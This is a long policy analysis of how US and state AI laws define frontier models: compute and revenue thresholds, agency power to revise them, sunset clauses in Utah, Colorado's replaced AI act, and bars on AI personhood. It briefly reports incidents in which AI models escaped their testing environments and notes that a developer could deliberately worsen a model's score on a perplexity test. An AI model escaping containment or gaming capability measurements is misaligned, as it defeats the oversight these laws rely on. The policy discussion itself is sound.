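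Whether a company faces SB 53's heavier duties will gradually depend less on the size of its models and more on its revenue, even if the Legislature never amends the definition. In Epoch AI's median projection, 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. Many of their developers may earn less than $500 million and face only the lighter duties.

The revenue threshold will become outdated at least as fast as the compute threshold, because small companies will become able to build dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train in 2026 will cost $1 million to match in 2028, even if the price of computing stays the same. A company with a few million dollars in revenue could then build it. Lowering the revenue threshold to cover that company would make no difference under SB 53's current compute test, because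 the new model would use only 10^24 operations. If revenue were the only test, the lower threshold would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

California is now considering rules that would reach such a company. In November 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed mandatory independent testing throughout development and state powers to order emergency shutdowns and to limit AI that designs its own successors. The shutdown power could be useful against a dangerous model of any size if the state knew the model existed. Independent testing at every stage would be harder to apply to every developer.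 If the Legislature requires this testing only for the most powerful models, it will need a threshold for that too, and it could let an agency change that threshold.

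## US federal proposals and the legal limits on delegation

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a federal law on frontier AI that would override much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. They published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in June 2026. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they differ on who may change that number.

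A third proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the most capable systems outright. The table compares all three.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | more than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $50 million | more than 10^26 operations | banned if it matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
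| Higher tiers | revenue above $500 million | revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; then above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | none |
| Who can change the line | Congress | a Commerce Department official, but only upwards | Congress |
| Scheduled review | every year from January 2028 | at least every two years | none in the sponsors' summary |
| Expiry | three years after enactment | none in the sponsors' summary | the ban is permanent; a pause on other advanced AI ends once federal rules exist |

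Other bills use the same number. A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Energy Department test any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### A number that expires

Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, would send Congress annual recommendations for updating the definitions. Like California's annual review, these could cover what a threshold measures as well as its value, and Congress could ignore them.

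The draft relies more on expiry. Its transparency duties, audits, override of state laws and the section establishing CAISI would all lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks by January 2028, and the duty would end in January 2030. Congress would be due two sets of recommendations before the law lapsed and a third on the day it did. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would be 125 times as large at the end of those three years. On Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a thousandfold over the same period.

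Three years is therefore a long time to leave the threshold unchanged. But to keep the law after that, Congress would have to vote on it again, and it could correct the threshold in the same bill. If Congress did nothing, the override of state laws would lapse too, so the states could presumably enforce their own laws again.

### A number that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the threshold's compute, revenue and spending figures. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published, the same delay that Congress imposed on the supercomputer notice level in 1997.

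The under secretary may only raise the compute threshold, even when the act's criteria support lowering it. Each threshold must be set at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. But the under secretary could not lower it even if models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations were found to have begun to present catastrophic risk.

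The FRONTIER Act's threshold also limits which models the Commerce Secretary could suspend. The Secretary could halt the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The power would not cover a dangerous model below 10^26 operations, because it would not count as a frontier model, and each increase in the threshold would exclude more models. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It is unclear whether states could still impose these duties for models below the federal threshold.

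The FRONTIER Act's tests of company size are better designed. They count revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and apply again on the first day of each month. The start-up from the discussion of California's law trained a frontier model in 2026 and earned $50 million that year and $600 million the next. Under the Great American AI Act draft, it would have no obligations until January 2028, because its 2026 revenue did not exceed $50 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a frontier developer as soon as it began training. If it had spent $1 billion on AI, it would become a large frontier developer in February 2027.

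The value of a power to raise the threshold also depends on the office that holds it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that the office would be unprepared and short of resources. The earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. An understaffed office would probably leave the threshold unchanged, which under this bill would at least keep large new models in the tier.

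### Definitions based on what a system can do

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by its abilities, which avoids the problem of a compute threshold becoming outdated. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary mentions no power for anyone but Congress to change these definitions.

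The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). Like the EU's list of high-risk uses, the bill's list would not cover an unlisted danger until the legislature added it.

The ban leaves much open to interpretation. If a model matched people at mathematics, programming and translation but not at running a business for a year, officials would have to decide whether that range was broad enough for the ban to apply. Someone could go to prison for up to 20 years depending on their decision. US courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that doesn't give fair warning of what it forbids, so a developer charged under the ban would have an obvious defence that it is too vague.

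Under the bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules that end the pause on advanced systems short of superintelligence, then approve each such system before deployment. Through its approvals, the department would in effect decide which systems count as superintelligence. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

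The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model law that delegated more than any of these bills. It would have let an agency revise every technical definition, including both the metrics and the threshold values. The agency could have responded to almost any technical change, but it would also have set the law's scope itself.

### The dispute over 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. He also said that Anthropic had proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

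McCandlish's statement relies on Anthropic's own figures. If they are right, most of the year's releases from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, were not frontier models under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, or under either Obernolte–Trahan text. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one larger model, but its legal duties to publish a safety framework and report on new models would apply only to models above the threshold. The under-inclusion that critics of compute thresholds predicted would already have happened, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government raise the threshold but not lower it to cover these models.

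A company could spend heavily and still stay entirely outside the FRONTIER Act. At the price used earlier, $1 for 10^18 operations, a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations costs $90 million, so a developer could train ten such models for $900 million without becoming a frontier developer.

Anthropic's proposal would close this gap for big companies. A firm that spends $1 billion on AI can easily afford a training run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $10 million, so the lower threshold would cover nearly all its important models. Start-ups and universities would be exempt because of their size, which addresses the main complaint against the EU's 10^25 threshold. The proposal would not address the concern about small companies with efficient, dangerous models. The lower threshold would also become outdated, since a tenfold cut offsets about one year of efficiency gains on Ho's best estimate,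 or a little over three years at the low end of Ho's range.

The Center for Data Innovation is more worried about the opposite error, including harmless models, and calls the cost of doing so "a compliance tax". It wants Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition based instead on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address, and to update it regularly in consultation with the private sector.

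Both complaints can be correct. A capability test addresses both errors if the tests are kept up to date, but duties that apply during training would still have to rely on a compute figure or a forecast. Consultation would also give the few large developers a chance to shape the definition that determines whether the law covers them. The Great American AI Act draft would not be enough to carry out the proposal, because it lets CAISI recommend definitions but not adopt them.

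### Limits measured by text prediction

OpenAI has proposed a third measure. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the metric, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

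Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a good model gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

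As a legal threshold, perplexity would have one clear advantage over compute. If a new method let a company train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the operations, the model would still reach the perplexity threshold but might fall below a compute threshold. Scaling laws also forecast perplexity fairly accurately, so a developer could estimate the result before starting a training run.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text,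 so a company at the limit could keep adding capability this way. It could also train its model to predict the test text slightly worse while leaving its other abilities intact.

These objections are strong against using perplexity alone but weaker against using it alongside a compute figure that includes post-training, because a company would then have to evade two measures that fail in different ways. OpenAI's proposal depends on agreement among companies, so the companies subject to the limits would also decide when to raise them. Congress could give that decision to an agency, but neither Obernolte–Trahan text would allow an agency to adopt perplexity, however good the evidence for it became.

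### How long a US agency needs

An agency with the power to change a threshold must usually follow the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, publishes the final rule and waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites agency estimates of the time needed that range from six months to more than four years. The Department of Transportation puts its average at 1.5 years and the Food and Drug Administration puts its average at 3.5 years, although a small change to a definition might be faster.

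The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews rules with large enough economic effects, unless the office or a statute waives the review. The review typically takes several months.

With the FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait, even a six-month rulemaking would take about a year in all, and one of average length for the Transportation Department would take about two years. South Korea revised its decree in about two months. A delay in raising a threshold mostly prolongs paperwork for companies whose models are harmless. If the act also allowed thresholds to be lowered, the same delay would leave newly dangerous models outside the law for one or two years. On Ho's best guess, the compute needed for such models would fall tenfold in one year or a hundredfold in two.

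An agency can skip some or all of the procedure for "good cause" if the normal steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Commerce Department used a separate exemption for export controls to shorten the wait for its chip rules, but that exemption probably wouldn't cover a domestic safety law. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe a closer precedent for frequent updates. For decades, officials set weekly limits on how much of certain farm products growers could sell. They relied on the good-cause exception because they could not predict the market and the weather more than a month ahead. A federal appeals court considered the practice in 1992.

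An AI agency would find that argument harder to make for routine updates. People already expect compute thresholds to become outdated, so a court could ask why the agency had not started sooner. The exception is better suited to surprises, such as the release of a small model that turns out to be very good at designing weapons.

When it writes the law, Congress can remove much of the delay by setting a deadline, shortening the comment period, or authorising interim final rules, which take effect before the agency receives comments. A deadline alone usually doesn't excuse an agency from taking comments, so Congress would do better to name the faster procedure. But faster procedures limit or delay public comments, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out supply useful information and make officials more accountable. Congress could reasonably allow interim rules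 for urgent reductions and require full notice and comment for everything else.

### Why the power should be explicit

A dispute about electric motors shows what happens when Congress does not explicitly give an agency the power to define a term. A federal energy efficiency law required the Department of Energy to set standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term left unclear whether some motors were covered. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 the court upheld the rule, finding that the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable.

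The court relied on *Chevron* deference, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abolished it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court hearing the motor case today would adopt whichever definition fitted the statute better, the department's or the manufacturers', and would give the department's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, warned that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding "what rules are going to constrain the development of A.I."

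*Legal Considerations* argues that the dissent probably overstates the effect on AI, because *Loper Bright* still lets Congress authorize an agency to define a term. The federal pesticide law, for example, defines a "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Someone who challenged such a declaration would have to show that the agency had exceeded its power or decided unreasonably, and offering a better definition of "pest" wouldn't be enough.

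The FRONTIER Act explicitly lets the under secretary raise the threshold, and separately requires rules on what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. But its section on rulemaking gives no power to specify how developers count operations, which is the kind of gap that led to the motor case. The bill would leave open whether compute used to generate artificial training data counts toward the threshold. The Commerce Department could publish its opinion, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide. Until one did, only the more cautious developers would include that compute.

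The bill's explicit power also has a drafting error. It refers to the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The twelfth definition is "frontier model" and *l* is the twelfth letter, so a court would almost certainly understand that Congress meant that definition. Congress could easily fix the error before anyone had a reason to litigate it.

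A definition that adjusts automatically can create the same legal problem. Suppose a federal statute copied the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. An agency would want to publish the equivalent figure for each year so that developers wouldn't have to calculate it. Unless the statute required the agency to do this, a developer just above the new figure could ask a court to reject it. *Legal Considerations* predicts that such challenges will succeed more often than before and that agencies will regulate more cautiously because of them.

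### When an explicit power is too narrow

Officials left a faulty measure of supercomputer speed in place for years because they believed they could change only the number. The FRONTIER Act would create the same problem for training compute, and after *Loper Bright* an agency would be less likely to succeed in interpreting its power broadly enough to cover a new measure. A judge would also probably read an express power to increase the threshold as ruling out a decrease.

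Congress could avoid this by giving the agency a very broad power, such as the power to set whatever technical conditions it thinks fit, but two constitutional doctrines make that risky.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it can let an agency make rules if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient. The Supreme Court has accepted instructions as loose as "generally fair and equitable", and it has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test under which Congress would have to make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

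The Court declined to tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission sets their contribution rate every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, because the statute set no numerical limit on how much the commission could collect. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute gave enough guidance by describing the fund's purpose and requiring that the money be "sufficient" for it.

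That reasoning helps a law with a movable threshold. Congress wouldn't have to set a maximum and minimum, as long as it stated what the threshold was meant to achieve. The FRONTIER Act's criteria would very likely satisfy the Court, even if the bill allowed reductions. The Center for AI Policy's model law would be more vulnerable to challenge if it gave less guidance, because the Court expects more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical term.

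The major questions doctrine is a greater danger to a broad delegated power. Under it, an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine and refused to read a general provision of the Clean Air Act as allowing a far-reaching rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The doctrine leaves the statute in force but limits what an agency can do under it.

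*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical in which Congress requires licences for frontier models and, much as Executive Order 14110 did, lets the Commerce Department define them through "technical conditions" that it updates as needed. The department uses a compute threshold for years, until someone invents a kind of system that reaches the same abilities with very little compute. The department then adds a capability test to cover it. A court might decide that Congress had not clearly authorised a licensing scheme for a whole new part of the industry, based on a less objective test, even though the words "technical conditions" seem broad enough.

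Congress therefore has to be specific about the kinds of change it allows. It could change the FRONTIER Act's clause to say "increase or decrease" instead of "increase", and to let the under secretary supplement or replace the compute measure with tests of capabilities that contribute to catastrophic risk. It could also let the department specify how developers count compute. A court would then have a clear authorisation for each step, and the existing criteria would supply the guiding principle. Congress would still have to anticipate the kinds of change needed, so an invention that made both compute and capability tests useless would require a new statute.

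Other federal laws keep their definitions current by referring to outside lists and standards. Federal food and drug law defines a "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a private reference work, and automatically includes later editions. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that an agency can't do this in its own regulations, because it has to name the edition it is adopting. Congress could define a frontier model by a standard that CAISI or a technical body keeps current. If it chose a private body, the companies that help write the standard would influence who must comply with it, and a challenger could object that Congress had delegated public power to a private organization.

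The Toxic Substances Control Act sorts chemicals by whether regulators already know them. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs clearance. *Legal Considerations* suggests that an AI law could likewise create a tier for models whose capabilities regulators don't yet understand, and remove models from it as they become familiar. The tier would then keep covering frontier models without anyone rewriting its definition. Familiarity alone can't be enough to remove a model, though, because regulators may come to understand it well and find that it is dangerous.

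### The case for a vote

The democratic objection to all these powers is that the threshold largely determines how much regulation there is. If unelected officials can move it freely, they decide which companies need audits and which models the government may suspend. Both chambers of Congress, and usually the president, must approve a threshold set in a statute. A statutory threshold is also much harder to challenge in court, because the *Loper Bright* and major questions arguments apply only to what an agency does with a statute.

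Under the FRONTIER Act, a new administration that disliked the law could also try to undo much of it by raising the threshold until few models were left in the tier. The criteria, the public comments and the courts would slow this down, but Congress wouldn't have to vote.

This weakens the best defence of an increase-only power, which is that officials may relax the law on their own but only elected representatives may extend it. Excluding dangerous models is as much a political decision as including harmless ones. If Congress does not trust an agency with that decision, it has reason to limit the agency's power to raise the threshold as well as its power to lower it.

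The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting to it, but Congress can't supervise delegated power this way. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a new law through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Presidents will rarely sign a law that cancels their own administration's rule. Congress could instead require that it approve each change by law before the change takes effect, but then the threshold would stay the same whenever Congress was too busy or divided to act.

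Congress could also write a range into the statute and let the agency move the number within it. The elected branches would set the limits, and a court could easily tell whether the agency had stayed inside them. The range would have to be wide. Suppose Congress started at 10^26 operations and allowed anything from 10^25 to 10^27. An agency that lowered the threshold to match efficiency gains would, on Ho's best guess, reach the bottom in a year, and one that raised it to match fivefold annual growth in the largest runs would reach the top in about 17 months. A range from 10^24 to 10^28 would last twice as long, but its highest figure would be ten thousand times its lowest, and the agency would again be making most of the decision.

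## Expiry dates and postponed starts in Utah and Colorado

A power to amend lets an agency correct one threshold, whereas a sunset clause returns the whole law to the legislature. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default, meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing. Congress must pass a bill to repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one, and because passing any bill is hard, the default has a large effect.

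The choice also affects who controls the law later. If a legislature delegates a decision, officials may take the law in a direction the legislature didn't want. A sunset clause keeps the decision with elected members, but a later majority may have different aims. The European Commission's power to amend the AI Act also has a limited term, but the term renews automatically if nobody acts.

### The case for temporary laws

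Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks. Legislators know little about such risks at first, and public alarm may push them to overreact. Voting later on whether to renew the law lets them use what they have learned since. It also gives companies, which often know more than legislators, a reason to be honest, because a company that misleads a committee will face it again at renewal. Venture capitalists similarly fund start-ups in stages and keep the option to stop.

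Ranchordás argues in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* that an experimental law needs more than an end date. It should also apply to a limited group, so that regulators can compare that group with everyone else, and it should be evaluated. Its duration should suit the industry. US tax credits for wind power came up for renewal every three years, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, so doubts about renewal slowed investment.

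In 2015 Portland, Oregon, let Uber and Lyft operate under a four-month pilot, extended it, and had recommendations for permanent rules after six months. However, Ranchordás (2021) reports in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that governments often politicise legal experiments, end them early and evaluate them badly.

### Lobbying and compliance

Kysar (2011) argues that legislatures should prefer permanent laws, because sunset clauses harm the political process and seldom give lawmakers better information. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that the argument is convincing for tax law but that Kysar applies it too broadly.

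Each renewal invites another round of lobbying, but a shorter law is also worth less to a lobbyist. Suppose a law gives an industry a benefit *v* each year, and the industry values each year's benefit at δ times the previous year's. In Gersen's simplest case, with no chance of repeal or extension, a permanent law is worth

*v* / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10*v*. A three-year law is worth *v* + 0.9*v* + 0.81*v*, or 2.71*v*, so the industry should pay only about a quarter as much for it. Total lobbying could still rise, because smaller groups that couldn't afford to seek a permanent law might try for a temporary one.

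AI safety laws mostly impose costs on companies, which makes expiry dates more useful to the laws' opponents. A company that dislikes a law with an expiry date only has to block its renewal, whereas it would have to win a vote to repeal a permanent law.

Companies may also be slow to invest in complying with a law that could lapse. Suppose a compliance system costs $300,000 to build and saves $100,000 a year compared with doing the work by hand. Under a permanent law, it pays for itself in three years. Under a two-year law, it saves $200,000 for certain and another $200,000 if the legislature renews the law for two more years. Ignoring interest, the company should build the system only if it thinks the chance of renewal is above 50%.

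If companies expect the law to lapse, they will put off the investment, and legislators will see higher running costs or weaker results than a permanent law would have produced. Gersen concludes that a legislature may therefore end a law it should have extended.

### What happens at expiry

In an earlier wave of sunset laws that began in 1976, about half of the US states passed laws that would end agencies or regulations unless the legislature renewed them after a review. The main complaint was that renewal became routine. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* describes most of these renewals as rubber-stamping, and Ranchordás reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 article.

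Gersen found a more mixed record in Congress. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it made extensive changes to the Superfund law on toxic waste when renewing it in 1986. Gersen calls this evidence anecdotal and notes that there is no comprehensive study.

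In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports on a later study of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of the laws passed by the first Knesset to 15.41% of those passed by the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures nearly always renew them. But the study challenged the supposed link between temporary laws and better regulation.

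Legislators may add a sunset clause simply to get a bill passed. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested whether these clauses win public support. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about a law with no sunset clause, an ordinary sunset clause, or one that depended on an evaluation. They also varied the law's topic and political slant, making 18 versions. Sunset clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The experiment measured public support for new laws, so it does not show what legislators do when an existing law is about to expire.

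Texas kept its system of sunset reviews and assigned them to a permanent commission. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission's latest results included 100 proposed changes to statutes, 106 instructions to agency managers and seven funding recommendations. The estimated net saving was $135 million over five years. These figures suggest that a deadline can lead to detailed revision when there are staff to prepare it. They don't show how many of the changes Texas would have made anyway. Estimating that would require comparing these laws with similar ones that had no expiry date.

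### Utah's extension

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and would have expired on 7 May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The act required licensed professionals, such as accountants, psychologists and nurses, to disclose when their clients were dealing with generative AI instead of a human.

The Utah Legislature passed two bills in 2025 that postponed the act's repeal. Its *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), or SB 332, moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027 and changed nothing else. SB 226 also extended the date, narrowed the disclosure duties, protected companies that make certain disclosures, set penalties, and gave the state's Division of Consumer Protection the power to make and enforce rules. The legislature therefore combined an expiry date with some delegation.

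In the same session, the Utah Legislature passed HB 452, which regulates mental health chatbots. The law exempts software that only gives scripted answers or connects people with a human therapist, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). HB 452 is in a separate chapter of the state code, and the legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) does not list that chapter among those due to expire, so the chatbot rules appear to be permanent.

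Utah's deadline coincided with real revision, but it is hard to tell how much the deadline contributed to it. SB 332 shows that lawmakers could have extended the act without reconsidering any of its duties, and they could have passed SB 226 without a deadline. The deadline did at least put the act on their agenda. Gersen cites 1992 research that found a similar effect in Congress, where expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs.

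The first term was also too short to produce much evidence. Utah's legislature holds its regular session at the start of each year, so the act had been in force for only about ten months when lawmakers voted. The repeal clause sets a date but doesn't require an evaluation. The act's AI Learning Laboratory, where the state studies AI products with their makers, was a better source of information because it could examine a few uses closely.

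The laboratory was operating in February 2026, and the repeal date was still 1 July 2027, according to an update to Werner's *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework* (2024). If that date stands, the last regular session before the repeal will be in early 2027. Lawmakers will then have almost three years of experience with the act, although the duties they revised in 2025 will have applied for less than two years.

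### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, had no expiry date, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and its duties were to start in February 2026. The legislature later moved the start to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays and failed amendments. Industry criticised the law heavily, and a Trump administration order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty.

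Elon Musk's company xAI also sued to challenge the law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature passed a replacement, SB26-189, on 9 May (Baker Botts, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*). Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law would have taken effect. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

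Like the EU's list of high-risk uses, both Colorado laws focus on a system's purpose instead of the compute used to train it. They concern "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education.

| | 2024 act | SB26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "high-risk" AI systems | automated decision-making technology that processes personal data |
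| Role in the decision | makes it or is a substantial factor in it | "materially influences" it |
| Main duties | manage risks and prevent algorithmic discrimination | give notice, keep records and provide for human review |

Under the 2024 act, an AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in a decision and could alter the result. If a landlord used software to rank applicants for a flat, the software would have been high-risk because the ranking could change who got the flat. On an ordinary reading of "materially influence", the new law covers the software only if the ranking significantly affects the landlord's choice. It would probably not cover a landlord who reads every application and ignores the ranking.

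The new test therefore excludes tools that make little difference, but it depends on how people use a tool, which its developer can't fully know in advance. It also gives the landlord a reason to play down the ranking's influence, much as a bank in South Korea might have an employee approve every automated lending decision.

Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls the revised law narrower than the original, but it may be broader in one respect. The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce outputs such as scores or rankings. Unless another provision exempts it, a conventional credit-scoring formula could meet that definition even if nobody would call it AI.

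Colorado's new act imposes much lighter duties than the one it replaced. The old act would have required organisations using high-risk systems to set up risk-management programmes, while the new one focuses on transparency, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

### Expiry compared with delay

If the legislatures had done nothing, Utah's act would have expired and Colorado's law would have taken effect. Supporters of the Utah act therefore had to win a vote by a fixed date, while opponents of the Colorado law needed the votes first to delay it and then to replace it. Colorado's approaching start date led to the bigger change, although the lawsuit and federal pressure also contributed.

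Utah's lawmakers were better placed to reconsider their law because it was already in force. They could ask professionals whether the disclosures worked and what they cost. Colorado's lawmakers had only forecasts of the burden and benefits, because no company had yet been required to comply. The delay also put off protection for Coloradans. Even if SB26-189 takes effect on time, they will have waited 11 months longer than under the original law's schedule, and the duties will be weaker.

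Repeated delay can also leave a law unused indefinitely. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) cites Britain's Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter but has never come into force. Ranchordás suggests "sunrise clauses", under which a rule takes effect only once specified conditions are met. Colorado could have tied its law's start to the availability of official guidance, much as the EU considered doing for its high-risk duties before it chose fixed dates. Such a condition would have given lawmakers a clearer test of whether a delay was justified, though they could still have changed the law.

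Neither approach is well suited to keeping a compute threshold up to date. Utah's extension lasts almost 26 months and the federal draft's period is three years, and both are long times to leave a threshold unchanged. An expiry date is more useful for making the legislature decide whether to keep the tier and its duties. For that decision, lawmakers need an independent evaluation several months before their last regular session before the expiry date, so they have time to write a new law if the old one has failed.

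## Fixed bars and proposed tiers in the legal status of AI

Two Utah laws on AI took effect on 1 May 2024. One is a disclosure act with an expiry date, which lawmakers have since moved to 2027. The other forbids the state from treating an AI system as a legal person and has no expiry date.

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties, for example by owning property, making contracts or being sued. Human beings, companies and towns are legal persons, but AI systems are not. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found one possible exception, a robot called Sophia that Saudi Arabia announced as a citizen in 2017, probably as a publicity stunt. A threshold for frontier models determines what a developer must do, whereas a tier of legal status would determine what the system itself could own, sign or owe.

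### Laws that bar AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American bar on AI personhood in 2022. *Personhood Status* (2022), a short section of the Idaho Code, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The first draft said only "animals", which on its face included people, and did not mention companies. The sponsor corrected both points within days. The final wording protects any company or other "legal or business entity" that Idaho recognised before July 2022, but on a strict reading it doesn't protect kinds of entity that Idaho creates later.

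Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists eleven categories, including AI, land and weather, to which no "governmental entity" may grant legal personhood. The term includes agencies, local governments, courts and the legislature. Including the legislature makes little difference, because a later legislature can repeal the statute, so the bar mainly stops courts from working out a status for AI case by case. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, called the law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), but a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the group was right.

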